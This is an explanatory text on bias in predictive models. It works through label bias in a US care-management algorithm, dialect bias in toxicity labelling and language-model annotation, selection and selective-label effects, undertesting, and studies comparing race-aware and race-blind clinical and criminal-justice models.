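The best-known case of label bias is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such tool at a large academic hospital, using its inputs, predictions and outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015.

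The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the current year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those with scores above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

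Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score. These measurements are a useful check on the count of conditions, which is itself a recorded label and leaves out undiagnosed illness. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count may understate how much sicker they were.

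The group-blind algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, so it looked fair by that measure. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The main problem was lower spending on Black patients at the same level of illness, rather than averaging over groups. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

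All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including poor transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Comparing average costs would not have exposed the problem, because Black patients cost more overall than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They were also much sicker, averaging 1.90 active conditions against 1.20.

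Obermeyer and colleagues made two estimates of the effect on who gets selected, which are not interchangeable. One was a simulation that replaced White patients above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could match this, because the swaps relied on health outcomes not yet known when the algorithm scored the patients.

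They also trained three new models without race, changing only the label. The table shows who and what was in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

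Changing the label from cost to health nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, although the model was still group-blind. But the selected patients then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a programme whose aims include saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost, the industry's usual label, was a reasonable choice.

Doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the highest predicted number of conditions would have given 26.9%.

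The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health and cost, keeping the rest of the system the same and still excluding race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Later guidance on medical models addresses labels. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, calls for a measure of need that does not depend on the training label or the features behind it. Without such a measure, an equity audit under the framework counts as informative only.

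In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Across all patients the prediction was almost exactly right (1.35 against 1.36), but it underestimated the number for Black patients by 0.65 more than for White patients.

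Part of the gap arose because the score was too low for the sickest patients of either race, and Black patients were more often among them. A cluster of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions contained 49% of the Black records and 33% of the White ones. Even within that cluster, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained one model on cost and another on health. The racial gap was 0.47 conditions smaller with the health label, though a gap of 0.13 remained. The model trained on cost also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. These figures describe the synthetic data and may not hold exactly for the original patients.

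### Dialect in toxic-language data

Systems that moderate online comments learn from examples that people have marked as toxic or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. A 2026 review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describes a study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) that found bias against the dialect in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

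The tweets in these comparisons might have differed in content as well as dialect, so the comparisons do not prove label bias. An experiment by Sap and colleagues provides better evidence. When they told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive.

In terms of the flip formula, annotators have a higher false-positive rate for African American English. Even a fairly low rate can have a large effect. Suppose 10% of tweets in any dialect are truly offensive, and annotators wrongly mark 10% of the harmless tweets in African American English. The recorded rate for that dialect is then 19%, almost double the true one. This example treats offensiveness as a fact, like whether a patient has diabetes, but people can disagree about whether a tweet is offensive, so someone has to choose whose judgement counts as the true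 outcome.

Annotators' attitudes explain some of the errors. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* adds that these annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so they made errors in both directions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators' race did not affect their ratings of the dialect. Recruiting more racially diverse annotators might therefore not be enough, and the paper suggests including people who speak or understand the dialect.

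Group-blindness offers little protection here. A toxicity classifier that receives only text can still detect dialect, so it can learn almost all of the annotators' harsher standard for some dialects.

The problem has persisted in newer systems. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers train on human preferences and use to shape the behaviour of chatbots. These models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American English, and they often gave higher scores to versions in White Mainstream English.

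Language models are now also used to annotate text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on the same messages written in both dialects. Eighteen labelled the African American English version toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The toxicity test used only 20 pairs of constructed messages, so the gap could be larger or smaller on real posts. But both messages in a pair had the same content, so differences in content can't explain the gap, as they might in comparisons between different tweets.

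When Törnberg rewrote self-introductions in African American English, all 19 models rated the writers as less hireable, by 31 points on average. In a separate test with names, all 19 rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than people with White-associated names. An audit that varied only the names would have suggested that the models had no bias against Black applicants.

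### Why accuracy on the recorded label misses the problem

Developers usually test a model on records held back from training. Those records come from the same doctors, police or annotators as the training data, so they contain the same kinds of errors. If the model has learned to reproduce these errors, the test counts them as correct predictions.

Group B again has a true risk of 20% and a recorded risk of 12%. The table compares a model that predicts 12% with one that predicts the correct 20%, using average squared error (lower is better).

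| Prediction for group B | Error on the recorded label | Error on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.1056 | 0.1664 |
| 20% | 0.1120 | 0.1600 |

The wrong model scores better when tested against the recorded labels, and a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Checking calibration separately in each group would not reveal the error, because the model that predicts 12% matches group B's records exactly, while the correct model seems to overestimate the group's risk by 8 percentage points.

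No other measure of accuracy can solve this problem if it uses only the features, the groups and the recorded labels. The four situations behind the recorded risks of 20% and 12% produce identical data, so any given model gets the same score in all of them. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could find the bias in the cost label only because a better-aligned outcome was available.

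Guerdan and colleagues distinguish measurement, which is choosing a label to stand for the true outcome, from predicting that label. Testing a model on held-out records checks only the prediction. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the care-management model because cost was a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people used.

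Testing the model against a second outcome can help, but overall accuracy may still hide the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found that their three models all predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, even though the Black share of the top 3% varied almost twofold between models. To see the bias, they had to compare the health of patients of different races who had the same score.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend Chouldechova and colleagues' Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which people imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and consider what concerns remain. For example, a hospital that perfectly forecast every patient's costs would still pass over some Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

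## Differences in who enters the data

A model can learn the wrong risk for a group even if every label is correct, because of who is in the data. "Underrepresentation" can refer to any of three separate problems:

- A group makes up a small share of the data, so its errors count for little in the average that developers minimise.
- A group has too few members for anyone to estimate its risks precisely, whatever its share.
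- People with the outcome enter the data at a different rate from people without it, which changes the risk that the records show.

Collecting more data the same way helps only when the data has too few members of a group, because it doesn't change each group's share of the data or the rates at which people enter it.

### A small share of the data

When developers minimise average loss, each group counts in proportion to its size. Wang and colleagues measure what splitting gains under this average, as well as under the worst-group loss behind their benefit-of-splitting. Let p be the smaller group's share of the population. Proposition 1 in their paper shows that split models can lower the average loss by at most

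**p × (mean gap between the two groups' risks, among members of the smaller group)**

The lower bound has the same form, but with the mean gap reduced by a measure of how much the groups' features differ. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the two bounds are equal. In that case, if a group makes up 5% of the population and the gap is 10 points everywhere, splitting lowers the average loss by half a point. A developer who looks only at the average loss will see almost no benefit from splitting, even though the group-blind model's prediction is 10 points off for every member of that group.

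Shrinking a group's share can even make the average error look better. In the earlier case, nine-tenths of group 1 is young, nine-tenths of group 2 is old, and the risk at either age is 10% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. If group 2 makes up 20% of the population, most old people belong to group 2, so the blind model with the lowest average absolute loss predicts 10% for the young and 20% for the old. Its average error is 1 point in each group.

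If group 2's share falls to 5%, most old people belong to group 1, so the best prediction for old people drops to 10%. Group 1's error falls to zero and group 2's rises to 10 points, but the average error over everyone falls from 1 point to half a point. With squared loss, the prediction for old people changes less abruptly, from 16.9% to 13.2%.

A blind model can fit a group badly even when the dataset represents it in proportion, such as when the group makes up 5% of both the country and the dataset. A small share has no direct effect on split models, and under covariate shift it does not harm a blind model that is flexible enough.

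### Too few examples

Split models depend on the number of people in each group. A group that makes up 1% of a million records has 10,000 members, while one that makes up half of 60 records has only 30.

Suppose that at some combination of features, group 2's risk is 20% and group 1's is 10%. If group 1 is large enough there, the blind prediction is close to 10%, which is about 10 points too low for group 2. A split model avoids that error but has to estimate the risk from only the n members of group 2 with those features. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), or about 13 points with 10 people and 4 points with 100. The split estimate has a lower expected squared error than the blind one only if n is more than 16. If group 1's risk were 18%, the blind prediction would be only about 2 points too low, and n would have to be more than 400.

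Theorem 4 in Wang and colleagues' paper covers whole families of models trained on limited data. It resembles their Theorem 3, but replaces the true quantities with ones measured on the training records and adds an error term of roughly

**√(D / size of the smaller group)**

D is the VC dimension, which measures the family's complexity by the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with ten features has a D of 11. Making the smaller group four times as large roughly halves the error term.

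The term raises the upper bound on the benefit of splitting and reduces the lower bound. The lower bound can therefore fall below zero, because splitting can hurt when data are limited.

The theorem is a poor guide to how much data a developer needs. With ten features, 10,000 people in each group and 95% confidence, the full formula gives an error term of about 0.64. The disagreement between the two groups' models can add at most 0.5 to the lower bound, which is too little to offset that error, so the theorem cannot guarantee any benefit. Yet splitting clearly helped on some of the 40 datasets in the same paper, none of which had more than 10,000 records per group.

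### Too little information about each person

A dataset can include plenty of people from a group and still contain little about each of them. A "thin" credit file, for example, covers only a few loans or a few years. Suppose half of the applicants with thin files have a 5% risk of default and half have a 25% risk, but nothing in the files shows which applicants are which. The best prediction is 15% for everyone. A lender who accepts risks up to 10% will reject them all, including the half with a 5% risk. The prediction is calibrated, and a model trained only on this group would make the same prediction.

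In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this problem using credit records for 50 million US consumers, linked to data on mortgages, lenders and demographics. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower than for other applicants.

They then tested whether the model or the data caused the difference. Training a separate model for each group or giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training barely narrowed the gap. This was true of logistic regression and of more advanced models with hundreds of features. Differences in the files' contents, such as how many loans they covered and whether they included past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default.

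So letting the model see the group would have helped little. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the random error in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In a simulation of mortgage lending, making the scores equally precise cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to borrowers whom it would have been efficient to accept in the first place. These figures depend on a model of lenders' decisions that assumes normally distributed risks and errors and leaves out interest rates. Thin files can also stay thin, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one.

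### When entry depends on the outcome

Selection bias can change the recorded risk itself. Write "in" for the event that a person enters the data. By Bayes' theorem, the risk among people with features x in group a who enter is

P(Y=1 | x, a, in) = P(in | Y=1, x, a) × P(Y=1 | x, a) / P(in | x, a)

The same equation holds with Y=0 in place of Y=1. Dividing one by the other cancels P(in | x, a) and leaves a formula for the odds, meaning the chance of having the outcome divided by the chance of not having it:

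**odds in the data = true odds × P(in | Y=1, x, a) / P(in | Y=0, x, a)**

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people with the same features and a true risk of illness of 20%, or odds of 0.25. Everyone in group A enters the data, but ill members of group B enter half as often as healthy ones. This halves group B's odds in the data to 0.125, a risk of 11.1%. For example, if all 800 healthy members of group B enter but only 100 of the 200 ill ones do, 100 of the group's 900 records are of ill people.

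The number of people recruited does not affect group B's recorded risk. If 10% of its healthy members and 5% of its ill members entered the data, there would be 80 healthy people and 10 ill ones, and the recorded risk would still be 11.1%. The blind prediction would change, because it depends on group B's share of the records. It is 15.8% with 900 people from group B and 19.3% with only 90, which is closer to the true 20% because fewer of the records are misleading. With a treatment threshold of 15%, the blind model correctly recommends treatment for everyone in both cases, while a group-aware model does not recommend it for group B.

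Losing half of the ill people from the data differs from missing half of the diagnoses. A person with a missed diagnosis stays in the data, labelled as healthy, so the flip formula for label bias applies.

| True risk | Recorded risk if half of the ill never enter | Recorded risk if half of the ill appear as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
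| 80% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

Selection multiplies the odds of the outcome by a constant, while missed diagnoses multiply the risk by a constant. Odds and risk are nearly equal when the outcome is rare, so the two errors then have almost the same effect. Their effects diverge as the outcome becomes more common.

Favier and colleagues derive the odds formula for the case where entry depends only on a person's outcome and group, so the multiplier is the same at every x. In that case, if two groups have equal true risks, one group's recorded odds must be a constant multiple of the other's. In one of their invented datasets, the odds of a positive label are 3/4 for men with a master's degree and 1 for men with a doctorate. For women they are 1/2 and 2/3, which is two-thirds of the men's odds at both levels. This pattern could come from selection when the true risks are equal, or from a real difference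 between men and women.

### When entry depends only on the features

If ill and healthy people with the same features and group enter the data at the same rate, the multiplier is 1 and the conditional risk does not change. Suppose a study recruits half of the young people in a town but only 5% of the old, whether or not they are ill. Of 1,000 old people with a risk of 20%, the study recruits 10 who are ill and 40 who are healthy, so the risk in the data is still 20%. The study has fewer old people to learn from, and its overall rate of illness may be wrong, but the risk at each age is right.

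This works only if the features include everything that links entry to the outcome. If recruiters also favour people who look unwell, and the data do not record appearance, ill people enter the data more often than healthy people with the same recorded features.

When a person's chance of entering the data depends on group as well as features, each group's own risk still doesn't change, but the blind prediction can shift, as in the earlier under-recruitment example.

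Pfohl and colleagues work out which models stay calibrated for each group in the full population. If entry into the data depends on features, group or both, the best group-aware model stays calibrated. The best group-blind model does too if the groups also have the same risk given the features. If entry depends on the outcome, neither model is guaranteed to stay calibrated.

When entry into the data depends only on the outcome, the group-aware model is wrong in the same way for every group. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it. By the odds formula, a true risk of 20% becomes a predicted risk of 33.3% in both groups. In another simulation, they kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but kept 50% of people with it in one group and 25% in the other. The same true risk becomes 13.5% in the first group and 7.2%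 in the second, so the same prediction corresponds to a different true risk in each group. When they tested the trained models on the full population, the calibration curves matched the theory.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

Past decisions often determine whose outcomes anyone can see. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. (Blattner and Nelson partly avoided it by checking whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other loans, such as car loans.)

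If decisions depend only on recorded features and group, the risk among the people selected, given those features and group, is still correct. But a judge can also see a defendant's behaviour in court, which the data may not record. Suppose 100 defendants in each group have the same record, and 30 of them would fail to return if released. The judge releases 80 from group A, of whom 20 fail to return, and 50 from group B, of whom 5 do. The data then show a risk of 25% for group A and 10% for group B, although the true risk is 30% in both. Group B looks safer because the judge was stricter with it. A blind model would predict 19.2% for both groups, which is too low.

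Selective labels can also undermine attempts to make a model fair, even when its risk estimates are correct. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, examine an adjustment that sets a separate cut-off for each group. In lending, the aim is for people who would repay to have the same approval rate in every group. Developers have to choose the cut-offs using data on past borrowers, who may differ from current applicants.

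Suppose each group has 100 creditworthy applicants, 50 who score 0.9 and 50 who score 0.6. In the past, the bank lent to all of them in group A. In group B, it lent to everyone who scored 0.9 but only one in five of those who scored 0.6, so the data contain 60 creditworthy people from group B, 50 of them with the higher score. A rule that approves only people who score 0.9 in group B therefore appears to accept 83% of its creditworthy members. To match this rate in group A, the rule must approve everyone who scores 0.9 and two-thirds of those who score 0.6. Among all applicants, however, the rule approves 83% of creditworthy people in group A and only 50% in group B.

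Kallus and Zhou call the remaining inequality "residual unfairness" and prove that, under certain conditions, it falls on the group that earlier decisions disadvantaged. If past screening raised the average score of accepted people in both groups, the effect depends on whether it raised one group's average more than the other's. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, cut-offs chosen from past borrowers were always stricter on the disadvantaged group than cut-offs chosen from all applicants.

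They also applied the adjustment to records of New York's stop-and-frisk policing, in which officers stopped and searched pedestrians. A model predicted who was carrying a weapon, and the cut-offs ensured that the rule would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in each racial group among those stopped. They then estimated the rates for the city's whole population:

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted |
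|---|---|
| White | 11% |
| Black | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% |
| Other | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 20% |

These percentages are rough because nobody recorded the people whom the police did not stop. Kallus and Zhou instead assumed that the model's other features, including officers' reasons for suspicion, were as common among residents as among stopped people of the same race in the same precinct. That seems unlikely, since those reasons helped officers decide whom to stop.

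### Patients whom nobody tested

Medical data have the same problem when only some patients are tested. A developer can drop untested patients, which may cause selection bias, or count them as healthy, which may cause label bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, so the true risk is 20%. If doctors test half of the ill patients and a quarter of the 800 healthy ones, the tests find 100 ill and 200 healthy patients. Dropping the untested patients gives a recorded risk of 33%, and counting them as healthy gives 10%.

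Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, study the practice of counting untested patients as healthy, which is common in models that predict sepsis and hospital infections. The alternative, training only on tested patients, might produce a model that applies only to the small fraction of patients whom doctors test. They call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". "Undertesting" means that one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. A group can have a lower testing rate without being undertested if its members are at lower risk.

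Undertesting can make a model perform worse for one group, depending on how the groups differ. Chang and colleagues measured performance by how well a model ranks ill people above healthy ones, both within each group and between groups. Their proofs assume that the features determine exactly who is ill.

If the groups have the same features and the same conditional risk, undertesting one of them creates no gap in performance. The blind model learns from the average of the two groups' labels, so undertesting worsens its predictions equally for both.

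If the groups differ only in their features, the result depends on which group doctors undertest. In simulations with ten features, undertesting the higher-risk group steadily widened the performance gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect, with a gap in AUC of at most 0.01, even when doctors missed almost all of that group's cases. Chang and colleagues explain that the higher-risk group contains most of the ill people, so undertesting it hides more cases.

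If the conditional risks differ between groups, even a group-aware model can develop a gap. It avoids one if doctors weigh each group's symptoms in proportion to how strongly they indicate true risk in that group, and so miss only the milder cases. But doctors who judge women by the typical male symptoms of a heart attack may miss women at high risk.

A model can be harmful even if it ranks patients almost equally well in each group. If doctors miss nearly all of a group's cases, a model can still rank the group's members in the right order while greatly underestimating their risk. Anyone who treats only patients above a fixed risk will then leave many of them untreated, and if the model also guides testing, its low predictions will lead to even fewer tests for the group.

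Chang and colleagues compared testing rates across 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a dataset that medical researchers often use. The rates differed significantly for seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, and Black patients were less likely to get all seven. This shows disparate censorship but not undertesting, because the comparison did not adjust for how much patients needed the tests.

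### Removing people and flipping labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, directly compared the effects of people missing from the data with those of wrong labels. They used five tabular datasets, on income, reoffending, violent crime, employment and credit, and two medical image datasets, of chest X-rays and skin conditions. They used one dataset twice, to compare groups by gender and by marital status, for eight comparisons in all. None of the models received the sensitive attribute as an input.

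The experiments simulated underrepresentation by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data. They simulated label bias by keeping the records but changing 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. A positive label usually meant a good outcome, such as a high income, or a condition that needs medical attention. The test data stayed unchanged, and each experiment ran ten times.

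The table shows the difference between the groups' true positive rates, the shares of actual positives that a model identifies. The tabular results are for logistic regression.

| Data and attribute | No change | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
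| Reoffending, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Violent crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Label bias mattered much more than undersampling. Removing 80% of the group changed the gap by at most 0.03. Removing all of it widened the gap significantly in only two comparisons, whereas flipping every positive label did so in six.

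The two exceptions were the reoffending and employment data, where the other features predicted race relatively poorly. A blind model that cannot tell the groups apart spreads the effect of the wrong labels over both groups. In the employment data, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell too, so wrong labels can do harm even when the gap between the groups stays stable.

With 20% of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the disadvantaged group was left out of training than when it was included. This is consistent with the selection example, where the blind prediction improved as group B's misleading records became fewer. But the evidence is weak, since only the comparison by marital status showed a difference larger than its standard deviation across repetitions. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting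 inclusion. They recommend using scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups to test models before using it to train them.

The original labels may also have contained errors, and the reoffending data may already reflect differences in policing. The researchers call their test data "unbiased" only in the sense that they added no bias to it.

The finding also covers only some kinds of underrepresentation. Ceccon and colleagues reduced the group's size and its share of the data without selecting people by outcome, so the group's conditional risk stayed the same. Selecting people by outcome could do far more damage. Removing all of the group's positive members, for example, would have left only negative records for the group, as flipping every positive label did.

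## Studies comparing models with and without the group

Ceccon and colleagues added the errors to their data, so they knew what they were. Most researchers have to use real records without knowing what errors they contain. Several teams have fitted the same kind of model to such records, with and without race as an input, and compared the results for each group.

### When a whole group's risk is higher or lower

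*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a model that predicts advanced breast cancer, meaning invasive cancer of stage II or higher. The model helps doctors decide how often to screen a woman and whether to add another type of scan. The data covered 931,186 US women aged 40 to 74, who had about 3.3 million screening mammograms and 1,870 advanced cancers. Both versions used age, family history, past biopsies, body mass index and breast density, and one also used race and ethnicity.

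The table gives the results for women screened every year. Cancer numbers are per 100,000 women over one year, and a ratio below 1 means the model predicted too few cancers.

| Group | Observed cancers | Predicted without race | Predicted/observed without race | Predicted/observed with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 83 | 51 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Other or multiple race | 52 | 43 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
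| Hispanic | 41 | 40 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| White | 40 | 44 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Asian | 30 | 39 | 1.28 | 1.00 |

White women had 71% of the annual mammograms, so by the averaging identity we would expect the blind model's predictions to be close to their risk. The other features carried some information about the difference between groups. The blind model predicted 7 more cancers per 100,000 for Black women than for White women, compared with an observed difference of 43.

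The perfect ratios in the last column are guaranteed if they were calculated on the data used to fit the model, because a logistic regression with a term for each group always matches each group's total in that data. Kerlikowske and colleagues describe testing on held-back records only for the AUC, so the ratios may be slightly worse for new patients.

The model flagged a woman as at intermediate or high risk if her predicted six-year risk was in the top quarter for the whole sample. Among Black women who had annual screening, 75.3% of advanced cancers were in flagged women when the model included race, and 47.5% when it did not. For Asian women, removing race raised the share from 6.1% to 16.7%.

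The AUC barely reflected these effects, falling from 0.682 with race to 0.677 without it. Among Black women alone, it was slightly higher without race (0.656 against 0.653). Adding race mostly moves all of a group's predictions up or down together, which barely affects how well the model ranks people within that group.

The model also flagged many more women who would not develop advanced cancer when it used race. It flagged 58.5% of all Black women with race and 24.1% without it. The roughly 34% of Black women who were flagged only when the model used race had about 28% of the group's advanced cancers. Their risk was therefore about four-fifths of the average for Black women, which is still roughly 1.7 times the average for White women. Kerlikowske and colleagues did not measure the harm from extra tests or try to find the best threshold.

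The difference in risk is probably real. All the women were having regular mammograms, and the diagnoses came from pathology databases and cancer registries, so missed cases are a less likely explanation than they would be for diabetes. The study does not identify the cause of the difference. The model had no measure of social disadvantage, which Kerlikowske and colleagues list as a feature developers might add.

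A similar pattern appears between men and women in predictions of reoffending. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal probation officers use to decide who needs the most intensive services. The score leaves out gender. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises their results for 14,310 offenders. Men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested again for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

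Among people with "moderate" scores of 10 to 12, 52% of men and 37% of women reoffended. If men made up four-fifths of this group, the combined rate would be 49%, which is 3 points too low for men and 12 points too high for women.

The score ranked men and women about equally well, and each extra point went with a similar increase in risk for both. Officers could therefore correct the error by reading the same score differently for men and women, as Skeem and colleagues suggest. Their study did not test a version of the tool that included gender, so it shows that the gender-blind score is wrong for women but not how well such a version would perform.

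An earlier study of the same tool, with more than 34,000 offenders, found no such problem for race. Black and White offenders with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested. Ignoring one attribute can therefore make a model harmful even if ignoring another does not. But both studies used arrests as the label, so differences in policing could hide a gap in offending between Black and White people, or explain part of the gap between men and women.

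The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of gender in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Loomis objected that his judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes gender into account. The developer keeps its method secret, and the two sides disagreed about how the tool uses gender. The state argued that the tool only compares offenders with others of the same gender.

The court reasoned in its opinion, available on FindLaw, that a tool that does not distinguish men from women "will misclassify both genders". It held that using gender made the score more accurate and did not violate Loomis's right to due process. The averaging identity supports the court's reasoning, although the errors for men will be small if most offenders are men.

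The ruling is narrow. Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, the kind that led the US Supreme Court to strike down an Oklahoma law setting different ages for men and women to buy weak beer, despite statistics offered in the law's defence. The Wisconsin court also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender, and it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The court's evidence on gender came from general crime statistics and legal commentary, and Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population.

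### When a feature means different things

Adjusting for each group's overall risk is not enough if a feature predicts the outcome in one group but not in another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found this with family history of colorectal cancer. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the south-eastern United States, of whom 69.1% were Black and the rest White.

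Among White participants, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the age-adjusted odds of developing colorectal cancer within ten years (95% CI 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98 (95% CI 0.72 to 1.29), so a reported family history showed no clear association with developing the cancer.

Zink and colleagues then built two models with the features of a standard US risk calculator, including screening history, smoking and exercise. One model was group-blind, and the other included race and let the effect of family history depend on race.

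| Odds ratio | Group-blind model | Group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported family history, White participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Reported family history, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Black compared with White, no reported family history | Not in the model | 1.38 |

The blind model's figure of 1.26 lies between the correct values for the two groups and is wrong for both. Adding race without the interaction would have left a milder form of the coupling problem that Dwork and colleagues describe.

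Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how reliably family history is recorded. A family history was reported by 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants, although cancer was slightly more common among Black participants. Black participants were also more likely to say they did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). If relatives' cancers often go unreported, a record of no family history is weaker evidence that a person is at low risk.

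But missing reports alone could hardly produce such a large difference. Suppose that 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, that it multiplied their risk by 1.74, and that only 5.9% reported it. The other 2.5% would be among the people with no reported history and raise that group's average risk by only about 2%. Those who reported a history would still have about 1.7 times the risk of those who did not. Even if 20% really had a family history, the ratio would be about 1.6, as long as reports went missing at random. It would fall to 1 only if many of the reported histories were wrong, or if family history mattered less for some other reason.

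Zink and colleagues accept that other kinds of misreporting and other statistical effects may contribute. Their result held when they adjusted for education, income and insurance, treated "don't know" answers differently, and changed how they defined a cancer case. For prediction, adjusting for race is the remedy whichever explanation is right, provided the cancer records are accurate. Zink and colleagues warn that it may not help if the label is biased.

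On held-back records, adding race raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613. It rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants. But Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the blind model, and 74.4% under the model that included race. The cancer rates in the two groups imply that about 72% of the people who developed cancer were Black. A programme that used the blind model to screen the top half would therefore have selected too few Black people.

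### When fewer errors for one group mean more for another

Adding race can also move errors between groups without reducing their number. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted whether colorectal cancer would return within three years in 4,230 members of one Californian health system who had had surgery for it. The cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

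They compared four models:

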